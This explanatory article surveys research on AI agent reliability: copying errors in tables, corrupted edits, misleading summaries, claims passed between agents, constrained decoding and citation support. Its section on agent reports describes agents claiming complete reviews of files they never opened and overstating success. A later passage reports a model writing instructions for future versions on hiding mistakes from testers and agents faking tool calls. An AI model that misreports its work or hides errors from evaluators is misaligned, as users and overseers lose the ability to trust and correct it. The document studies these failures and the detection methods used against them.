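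DeLong asked Claude Opus 4.8 to investigate. It compared the message with the file's timestamp and the job's logs, and reported dozens of similar inventions going back to June. It recommended forwarding the script's own line to the chat. DeLong wondered whether to trust this diagnosis, since it also came from a model, but anyone with access to the computer can check the file's date.

### Copying a list of flights

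In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Hoang measured such errors in a commercial AI travel agent. Hoang saved real results from two flight search services and used them as the correct answers. The model received a list of flights and a fixed instruction to present it. It did not have to interpret a request or filter anything, so any difference between the list and the answer was an error in presentation.

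The experiment had 200 trials, with 50 queries each delivered in four ways. In three of these, the model wrote out the flights itself, as a table in Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), a block of JSON (a structured format that programs can read), or JSON with an enforced schema. The fourth bypassed the model.

Hoang scored each answer by its *field fidelity*, the share of fields, such as departure times and prices, that match the source. If an answer lists ten flights with 15 fields each and gets three of the 150 values wrong, it scores 0.98. An answer with the wrong number of flights scores zero, however many values are right. In a follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026), Hoang justifies this rule by pointing out that a user will never learn about a flight missing from the table.

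The three formats had an average fidelity of 0.87 to 0.89, which Hoang describes as 11% to 13% of cells corrupted. The errors included wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows. Under the rule about missing flights, a format with 44 of the 50 lists copied perfectly and one flight missing from each of the other six would also score 0.88, so the average does not imply that one cell in eight was wrong in a typical table.

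The formats did about equally well, which is not surprising because the model has to regenerate every value in each one. An enforced schema can require a time in the departure field, but it will accept 14:55 in place of 14:35.

The differences appeared on the longest lists. Some answers left out rows without warning, and others hit a streaming limit that dropped the connection every time. Only the enforced schema completed these lists, and it took 1.5 times as long. A dropped connection is obvious to the user, but a table with ten flights missing can look complete, and the averages do not show this difference.

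### Sending the data straight to the screen

In the fourth condition, the system sent the flights to the user's screen as data. It used server-sent events, which are messages a server pushes to a web page over an open connection. Ordinary code drew the table from these messages, and the model wrote only the surrounding text. This method had a fidelity of 100% and was 3.8 times faster than Markdown.

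The 100% score for field fidelity follows from the design. Field fidelity compares the values on the screen with the values the tool returned, and here they are the same data. The model doesn't handle the values, so a weaker model would get the same score, and only a fault in the code could lower it. The score also doesn't show that the search service's own data were right.

### Longer tables and follow-up questions

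The follow-up tested whole conversations about flights bookable with loyalty points. Hoang, whose employer, AwardWise, runs the agent, compared two versions of it, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, the search results go into the model's context. When the user asks for "only morning departures", the model works out which flights remain and writes a new table. In the version customers use, the model turns the request into filter settings. Ordinary code applies these to the stored results, and the screen shows the rows directly.

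Over 24 scripted conversations, each run three times, the version with direct display gave a fully correct table in 92.3% of 339 turns, compared with 45.7% for the version that rewrote the table. The versions also differ in how they store and filter the results, so copying alone does not explain the gap.

The length of the table affected errors the most. Hoang took six long search results, gave the model only the first rows of each, and asked it for the afternoon departures. Each percentage in the table covers 18 runs.

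| Rows supplied | Correct when the model rewrites the table | Correct with direct display |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 100% |
| 25 | 44% | 100% |
| 50 | 39% | 100% |
| 100 | 6% | 100% |

Stronger models handled longer tables better. In a similar test on one of these search results, GPT-4o-mini failed most of the time with ten rows, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 67% of the time with 100 rows and 50% with 198. None of the models tested is recent, and current ones would probably do better. But a better model still has to generate every row again, which takes time and money. Over the full set of conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correct tables in 72.0% of turns when it rewrote them, and each turn cost twelve times as much as direct display with the cheaper Flash model.

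Most of the wrong tables contained only real data. Hoang examined 99 failures from the tests of table length, and in 96 of them the values were almost all correct but the table had the wrong set of rows. In one conversation, the model showed 55 of 74 flights. When the user then asked for afternoon departures, the model showed 45, although there were only 11. It had filtered its own shortened table instead of the search results, and filtered it incorrectly.

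After a wrong table, the next one was also wrong 71.9% of the time, compared with 31.4% after a correct one. Table length probably explains part of this difference, since a long result tends to cause errors on every turn. With direct display, the code rereads the stored results each time, so a wrong table on one turn does not affect the next.

The model invented whole tables only when the results it needed were missing. In one run, the search never ran, and when the user asked for flights under 10,800 points, the model listed two that were not in the real results. It then filtered and sorted those two for the rest of the conversation. A working search would have found 27. When the same failure happened with direct display, the user saw an empty table and could tell that something was wrong.

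Displaying records directly works for flights because the user wants to see them unchanged, but it is less useful when the task is to change a document. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 fields of work. Each edit was paired with a second that exactly reversed it. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merged the files back in date order. After ten such pairs, the document should have been identical to the original.

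The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Laban and colleagues also tested four models with tools for reading and writing files and running code, and these models scored 6 points lower on average with the tools than without them. The edits required an understanding of the text, and the models wrote files out again more often than they changed them with code. The harness was basic, so a better one might reduce the damage.

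### Summaries used as memory

When a conversation gets too long, an agent may replace the earlier messages with a summary. The summary can contain copying errors like those in the flight tables, but it can also make an open question look settled. Suppose a customer has placed two orders, each for a kettle, and writes that "the kettle" arrived cracked. The messages don't show which one, but the summary might state that the customer wants a refund for the first. A gate could confirm that this order exists, belongs to the customer and contains a kettle, and the agent could still refund the wrong one.

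In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that begin with an ambiguous request and clarify it later. In their opening example, a user wants to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting and keeps some of the board-meeting style even after the user explains that the memo is about a failed software release. The main experiments used 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding. Including smaller tests, there were 7,160 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

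In a separate analysis of summaries, 62.5% presented an unresolved question as settled. Only 5.0% contained the wrong interpretation, which suggests that most of the questions settled too early were not settled wrongly. Both percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 40 summaries, so the true shares could be quite different.

Models that worked from a summary completed more tasks than models that had the full history (48.7% compared with 43.2%), but their answers kept more traces of interpretations that the user had since ruled out (an average score of 0.228 compared with 0.177). The score was higher, at 0.295, when the model had to keep a record with a single current interpretation. It was highest, at 1.029, when the model listed several interpretations, possibly because nothing removed the ones that the user had ruled out. Lin and colleagues suggest that a record should show whether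 each assumption is tentative, confirmed, unresolved or ruled out. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the answers, including its own, so the smaller differences deserve some caution.

Lin and colleagues also tested a remedy. After the user clarified the request, the researchers instructed the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild its answer from the clarified version. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the score for leftover traces fell from 0.100 to zero. The success rates are consistent with 7 and 11 successes out of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lin and colleagues describe the test as small and do not claim that an instruction solves the problem.

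### False claims passed between agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents that read each other's output. If one agent invents a claim, the next receives it with nothing to distinguish it from a verified fact.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) traced claims through 500 chains of two or three agents. The first agent in each chain wrote about a topic such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new version. The table shows what happened to the claims from one agent to the next.

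| Change by the next agent | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
| Kept a false claim | 21.3% |
| Weakened a false claim | 19.4% |
| Deleted a claim | 11.4% |
| Amplified a false claim | 7.3% |
| Distorted or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Changed the meaning in another way | 1.6% |

In 28.6% of cases, a false claim stayed just as strong or became worse. The later agents still improved the text overall. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported content, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, probably because the agents removed some true details along with the false ones.

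Part of the improvement may come from the choice of models. The averages that Jamshidi and colleagues report imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these chains and that Llama 3 70B, which had the lowest score for unsupported content, always wrote last. They also tried other orders, and with GPT-5.3 last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338. This was worse than with Llama last but better than the score of about 0.42 that GPT-5.3 got when it wrote first, so reading the earlier answers seems to have helped.

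These were topics of general knowledge, so a later agent could correct a mistake about photosynthesis from its training, but it would have to look up the order to correct an invented order number. A developer can make that lookup easier by having agents pass on a reference to each database record along with their description of it, so that the next agent can read the original.

### What the model still has to write

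Direct display keeps the values correct, but the model may still choose the wrong records. In Hoang's follow-up, the version with direct display failed in 26 turns. In 22 of them, the model had chosen the wrong filter settings, so the user saw accurate details of the wrong flights. The results also depended on how well the model interpreted requests. With GPT-4o-mini, 67.0% of turns were correct even with direct display.

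Gemini 2.5 Flash's filter settings differed from the reference in 27.2% of turns, but in about three quarters of those turns they still selected exactly the right flights. A developer could show the settings above the table, so that a user who asked for morning flights can see if the filter is set to afternoon.

The text around the table can also contain errors. To write that the cheapest flight leaves at 9:10, a model has to take the price and the time from the same row. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes models, especially smaller ones, that confuse columns or miss a row when they answer questions about a table. AwardWise avoids this by giving the model only the number of results and the search settings, not the results themselves. This prevents misquoted flights, but it also means the model cannot comment on any of them.

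A traveller may ask for advice that no field in the table contains, such as whether a cheaper flight is worth a 40-minute connection. The model then has to read the flight records and weigh the saving against the risk of missing the second flight. If the table is displayed next to the advice, the traveller can check the price and the connection time, but still has to judge whether the recommendation makes sense.

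## What agents say they did

A traveller can compare an agent's advice with the flight times displayed beside it, but someone who asks an agent to review 240 documents usually has only the agent's report of what it did, unless they are willing to read a log of every tool call. Two studies from autumn 2026 compared such reports with the logs. One gave agents long review tasks and counted the files they opened, and the other examined reports from developers' real coding sessions.

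### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) says an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that its own log contradicts. This definition does not depend on the agent's intent or the quality of its work.

The team built five tasks, each asking for a one-page brief on a folder of files, and planted defects in some of the files.

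| Task | Files | Defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 | It stores full card numbers |
| Review a company's infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm triggers no response |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 | It checks permission for only the first account in a batch |
| Vet a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
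| Plan a software team's next block of work | 519 | 3 | A backup job fails without raising an error |

The prompts asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to claim that the review was complete. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every folder fitted easily into their context windows, so they did not have to skip files for lack of space. Four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews.

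A script counted a file as touched if any tool call's output contained at least one line found only in that file. This test is lenient because one line of a long file is enough. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's final message and saved brief with the list of touched files, and sorted the incomplete reviews into three groups.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
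| Agent skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Agent skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Agent skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it leaves out the gap or denies it, and 80.4% of the incomplete reviews had a misleading report. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 made an outright false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews but left out the gap in 54. The judge assessed each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts matched in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had denied the gap or left it out.

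In one review of the proofs, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and wrote that it had read all 240 in full. A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. It had compiled them all, but it never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the model what is in it. Claude Opus 5 did much better in one of its proof reviews, reporting that it had read 74 proofs line by line and describing 113 unread ones as the main gap in its findings.

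These rates do not apply to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

### Overclaiming and missed defects

Before the experiment, the team confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect and stopped reporting it once they had repaired it. The next table shows how many defects the agents missed in the full tasks.

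| Outcome | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Agent skipped files and did not mention it | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Agent skipped files and claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Agent skipped files and disclosed it | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. They missed more because of what they hadn't read, not because of the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines needed to identify it, but only 1.8% of the time when some or all of those lines were missing. Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed the most defects, partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were harder to spot. But people reading their reports knew there was more to check, while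 a false claim of a complete review gave readers a reason to stop looking.

Splitting the reading among several agents closes some of the gaps. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the team either required the main agent to pass parts of the review to subagents or forbade it to. With subagents, the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. But 93.8% of the incomplete reviews had a misleading report, up from 80.7%. Users still received fewer misleading reports with subagents, 183 compared with 276, but only because fewer reviews were incomplete.

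### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against session logs. Each report came from a different, randomly chosen session in SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers had logged while working on public code. A claim counted as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or it clearly went beyond what the log established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

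To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, the team studied a separate set of cases in which the agent admitted an error after a user challenged a claim. They were able to classify 339 claims.

| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent announced that all changes were in place, but two controls on the page still worked the old way |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
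| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for silent audio without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent placed a fix in a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

Some claims fall into two categories, so the counts add up to more than 339. Within overstated success, there were 110 claims in which the agent said something was complete when a part was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour under a condition the code did not handle, and in 56, it treated an intermediate step as proof of a working result. In one of those 56 cases, a plugin passed a start-up test that used a stand-in for the real service. The agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt.

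The percentages probably depend on what users notice. A plugin that hangs is hard to miss, but few people recount the items on a to-do list, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of the ones users noticed. The developers also chose to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

### Tests passed, nothing delivered

In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. The changes were on a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project's repository. The agent merged the code and ran 225 tests, which all passed. It then pushed the result and reported "Done."

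The developer then saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had pushed its work to a new branch in the main repository, which the pull request did not follow. The agent first tried another branch name, which changed nothing. Eventually it identified the contributor's fork, pushed the merged code there and confirmed that the pull request contained it.

In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, repairs like this took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes.

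A gate on actions would probably have allowed the first push, because the repository existed, the agent had permission to write to it and the code had passed its tests. To block the push, the gate would have needed data on which branch the pull request followed. Even then, it would have checked only the push and not the agent's false statement, "Done", which was a claim about the whole task.

A gate has nothing to check when the error is an omission, as with the forgotten alarm and the 239 proofs that Sonnet 5 didn't read. An agent can also report falsely because a refusal reaches it too late or because it miscopies a field, but in these cases the tools worked and the log was accurate.

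The check BLACKSWAN runs when the agent tries to finish comes closer, because it covers the whole task. But it does not compare the agent's final message with the log, so an agent could finish the task and still describe it wrongly.

### Obstacles left out of the report

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it disclosed a similar weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding that both models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, although they performed about as well on most other alignment tests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is investigating the causes.

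Suppose a manager asks an agent for the total sales of three shops, and the file for one shop is missing. If the agent adds up the other two and reports the total without mentioning the missing file, all its actions are valid and its arithmetic is right, but the manager will think the total covers all three shops.

This kind of obstacle is easier to find in the records than an unread file, because a failed call leaves an error in the log. The harness could list every call that failed and never succeeded when retried, and attach the list to the report. Some of these errors would be irrelevant, since agents often try a wrong path and find another way, but a short list would still let the manager spot the missing shop.

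### Building the report from receipts

The harness can write other parts of the report too. Smyth and colleagues' coverage script needed only the log and the list of files, not a model. If Claude Code had shown the same count next to Sonnet 5's message, the user would have seen that the agent had opened one of the 240 proofs. This applies the method from the flight tables to the agent's own actions.

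Such a count shows only that the agent opened the files. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. An agent can also read a whole file without checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to approve. In some runs, the model opened the file and approved the proof, restating the faulty step in its correct form as if the proof had contained the standard argument. It also asserted in these runs that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none.

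Similarly, a receipt for the push would prove that the agent pushed the code, but the developer needed to know whether the pull request had changed. The harness could check this by looking up the latest version of the code in the pull request and comparing it with the agent's. This takes one query, but someone has to work out in advance which query would confirm the result for each kind of task.

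### Checking each claim against the log

A model can check claims that can't be verified with a single query. Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, on GPT-6 Astra. It receives the report and the log up to that point, picks out the checkable claims and compares each one with the log, using the four categories as a guide. It returns a verdict with supporting evidence. The baseline was the same model with access to the same material and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

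The team tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two kinds of claim. These figures imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms, or roughly one for every ten reports.

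In one report, the agent described a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught this error, which the baseline missed. In another report, the agent stated that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file, and the annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

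The accuracy applies only to claims that could be confirmed or refuted from the log, since the team excluded the rest. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. The comparison doesn't show how much the categories contributed, because FaithDetector differed from the baseline in other ways.

With one false alarm in ten reports, the detector seems accurate enough to run before a report reaches the user, since a false alarm would only lead to a second look. Using it to train agents is riskier because, as Yang and colleagues point out, agents may learn to evade an imperfect detector. A reward for avoiding false claims would also favour reports with very little information. They suggest testing whether a scoring method gives a good score only to the accurate version of a report, and not to an overstated version or one so cautious that it leaves out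 real progress.

### Naming what was not done

Yang and colleagues propose a fuller report for the plugin that hung. The agent would give the result of the test with the stand-in service and add that start-up with the real service was still unchecked. The user would then have known what to try next. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether such reports change what users do.

Asking an agent to describe its coverage is not enough to get an accurate description. The prompts in the file reviews included this request, but four out of five incomplete reviews still had a misleading report. An instruction tied to a specific event, such as an error message, may be easier to follow. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's guide for developers includes prompts of this kind, with instructions for the model to state its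 assumptions and to stop and ask when something blocks it.

If the request covers a definite set of items, such as the files in a folder, the harness can list the ones the agent didn't touch. This would have exposed every incomplete review in the experiment, whatever the agent wrote. It works less well for a request to make a website faster or find out why a service crashes, because no list defines when the work is complete. A reader then has to rely on the agent's account of what remains, or on a check like FaithDetector's.

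### Carelessness and deception

Neither study measured intent, and most of the evidence fits several explanations. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so it is unlikely that they had just overlooked a few files. The model could be claiming full coverage because reviews usually do, with little regard to the log, or it could be concealing the gap, and the text of the report would be the same in both cases.

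Smyth and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the misleading reports. If graders see only the final message, a report that discloses a gap may score lower than one that presents the work as complete. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and then rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The experiment did not test whether training was a cause. Even if it was, that would not show whether the models intended to mislead, since training could produce either a careless habit or a strategy.

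OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", but a model might leave out an obstacle without intending to deceive, because it writes short reports. GPT-6.2 Astra writes more briefly by default than earlier models.

Other incidents are harder to attribute to carelessness. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, repeatedly added instructions for its future versions on how to hide mistakes from testers. These instructions are direct evidence of concealment, which would otherwise have to be inferred from a false report. Smyth and colleagues also cite an investigation by the evaluator METR into OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a grader to inspect their logs, and at least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear evidence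 of faked tool calls.

Checking an agent's claims against the log catches false ones, whether they come from carelessness or deception, but only if the log is genuine. The software that runs the tools should therefore sign each receipt or keep the log where the agent cannot write to it.

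## Other constraints: fixed formats, retrieval and training to abstain

Gates and log checks examine text the model has already produced, but developers can also act earlier. A fixed format limits what the model can output, retrieval adds documents to its input, and training can make it more likely to abstain when it lacks the answer. The table compares these methods with a gate.

| Method | What it changes | When it acts | What it guarantees | Errors that get through |
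|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | The form of the output | During generation | A program can parse the output | Wrong values in the right form |
| Retrieval | The material in the prompt | Before generation | At most, that a cited document exists | Claims that the document does not support |
| Training to abstain | How readily the model guesses | Before deployment | Nothing about any single answer | Errors the model is confident about |
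| Gate | Which actions run | Before execution | Whatever its check establishes | Errors outside the check |

### Removing tokens that break the format

A developer can ask for a format in the prompt or enforce it with *constrained decoding*. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break a grammar or schema and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. The new probability of an allowed token s is

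P(s) / Z,

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to all the allowed tokens.

Suppose a bank's agent has to fill in an account number that it has never seen. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "unknown" and 0.4 to the digits, including 0.1 to "4". If the schema allows only digits, the total probability of the allowed tokens, Z, is 0.4, and the probability of "4" rises to 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. The other digits rise in proportion. The schema therefore makes the model confabulate a whole account number when it would probably have abstained.

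Allowing a null value can prevent this. If the model puts its 0.6 on null instead of "unknown", the schema removes nothing and "4" stays at 0.1. But the decoder does not move probability from "unknown" to null, even though the two mean the same thing. If the model puts 0.6 on "unknown", 0.02 on null and 0.38 on digits, the schema removes "unknown" and null ends up with only 0.02 / 0.40, or 5%. The prompt therefore has to define null as a missing value.

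The same rescaling can make a model more accurate. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcing a format changes the probability of the correct answer from P to P / Z\*, where Z\* is the product of the Z values at each step of that answer. Z\* is at most 1, so the probability cannot fall. If the agent has seen the account number and the number begins with 4, rescaling at the first step makes the correct answer 2.5 times as likely.

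The proof assumes that the format allows the correct answer. When the agent has never seen the number, the correct answer is "unknown", and a digits-only field cuts the probability of that answer from 0.6 to 0. The proof also holds the prompt and the model's earlier reasoning fixed, so it doesn't cover a format that prevents the model from reasoning before it answers.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) steers decoding with a running safety cost instead of a grammar. Its guarantee concerns safety, so an output can satisfy it and still contain an invented account number.

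### When formats help and hurt accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues tested their argument on open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of several names. It reasoned freely, and a second step extracted the answer. Constraining only the extraction raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points across six models. The most consistent gains came from ruling out invalid answers, for instance by type or length.

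Other researchers have measured large losses. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it. The effect of asking ranged from a gain of 5.7 points in accuracy to a loss of 3.4. Enforcement then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. A grammar that applies from the first token can stop a model from reasoning before it answers, whereas Nguyen and colleagues compared answers that followed the same reasoning. When they had models reason inside a JSON field instead, the results varied widely. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 71.6% on the letter task, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 86.9% when it reasoned freely and only its answer was constrained.

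The result most relevant to agents comes from *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), which tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 requests to schedule a meeting. When the model was only prompted for JSON, 91.5% of its tool calls were correct, but 48.0% were when the decoder enforced the schema. Every call was valid in both cases. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, only the duration was wrong. For example, a user asked for 30 minutes and the call specified 180, which a calendar would have accepted. Lost reasoning doesn't obviously explain this drop in accuracy.

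The model already produced valid calls without enforcement, so enforcement should have ruled out little of its output. The grammar may have required spacing or a field order that the model would not have chosen, and the unfamiliar text may have made the next value less reliable.

Fixed formats can also make large models less accurate. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that enforcing JSON lowered Hermes-4-405B's first-attempt accuracy from 92.5% to 35.0%, but raised a weaker model's from 0% to 75%.

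A developer can avoid much of the risk by letting the model answer freely and then using code to convert the answer to the required format. Ray's calendar calls stayed 91.5% correct with this method. Counting outputs that are valid but wrong is also useful, because the share of valid outputs can be misleading. In a broader test of three models with under 2 billion parameters, enforcing the format raised that share from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0% and the share of valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

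### Fields that leave no room for "unknown"

The account number example assumes that a model which would abstain in prose will invent a value when the format requires one. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this on 13 models. Each model received a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people were reacting, so any specific description was made up. The table shows how often six of the models made one up.

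| Model | Prose | Fields that allow "insufficient evidence" or null | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 behaved like the model in the bank example, and an escape value solved the problem. The escape value helped the nine open models much less, and they still invented a reaction 60% to 100% of the time. Most of them also invented one when they answered in prose, so the format was not the main cause. Usman then enforced a grammar that allowed the escape value. In 200 trials, five open models used the escape value 12 times for the level of controversy and never for the sentiment, the main themes or the sample reaction.

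Haiku and Opus scored well on required fields largely because they broke the format. Haiku wrote a refusal in prose in all 40 trials, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. A program that expects JSON would treat such a reply as an error. An error is better than writing a wrong value, but the harness has to handle it.

A second test used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it invented one in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because it could write in the text field that none was available. Opus returned valid JSON but used its own structure, giving a status of insufficient data and a reason. When the transcript was present, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so their refusals were not just general caution.

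An instruction in the prompt is a weak substitute for an escape value. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment, but the instruction made no difference to four of them when the fields were required. This part of the experiment had only ten trials per model.

Some developers deliberately ask for filler. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, instructs models to fill a missing required field with a default, such as a hash sign for text or the first permitted value of a list. The hash sign is easy to recognise later, but the first permitted value looks like real data. *ExtractBench* (2026) instead distinguishes a field marked null from one missing from the output, and counts any value given where the correct value is null as a hallucination.

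When a model fills in a form that describes a document, it can enter null for a missing value. A refund tool can't process a null order number, so the format should offer the agent a different action, such as looking up the customer's orders or asking a question.

### Answers with citations

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents or the web and adds the results to the prompt, and the model answers from them, usually with citations. This can supply a missing fact, which neither a format nor repeated sampling can do. But it doesn't restrict the answer, so the model can still misread a document, combine two of them wrongly or add something from its training. The software can make sure that every citation leads to a real passage, but not that the passage supports the sentence that cites it.

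In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often it does. They gave 14 models web search and research questions, then checked each claim against its cited page. The table shows results for six commercial models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
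| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Between 23% and 61% of these models' cited claims therefore lacked support. The true figures may be somewhat lower because, when a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may have belonged to only some of them. A language model made the judgements, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of them.

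More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many passages.

The rates depend heavily on the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. On the unsolved biomedical questions in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), agents produced 4,649 citations to papers that exist. Of these, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. With a second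 judge model, the last figure was 10.6%.

An unsupported claim can still be true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that some claims had support in a different source cited in the same answer, or in a search result that the model never cited. Claims without support in any of these places were less factual. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the 2025 release of GPT-5, measures truth instead of support. In it, 4.5% of claims from GPT-5 with reasoning were incorrect, compared with 12.7% from the earlier o3.

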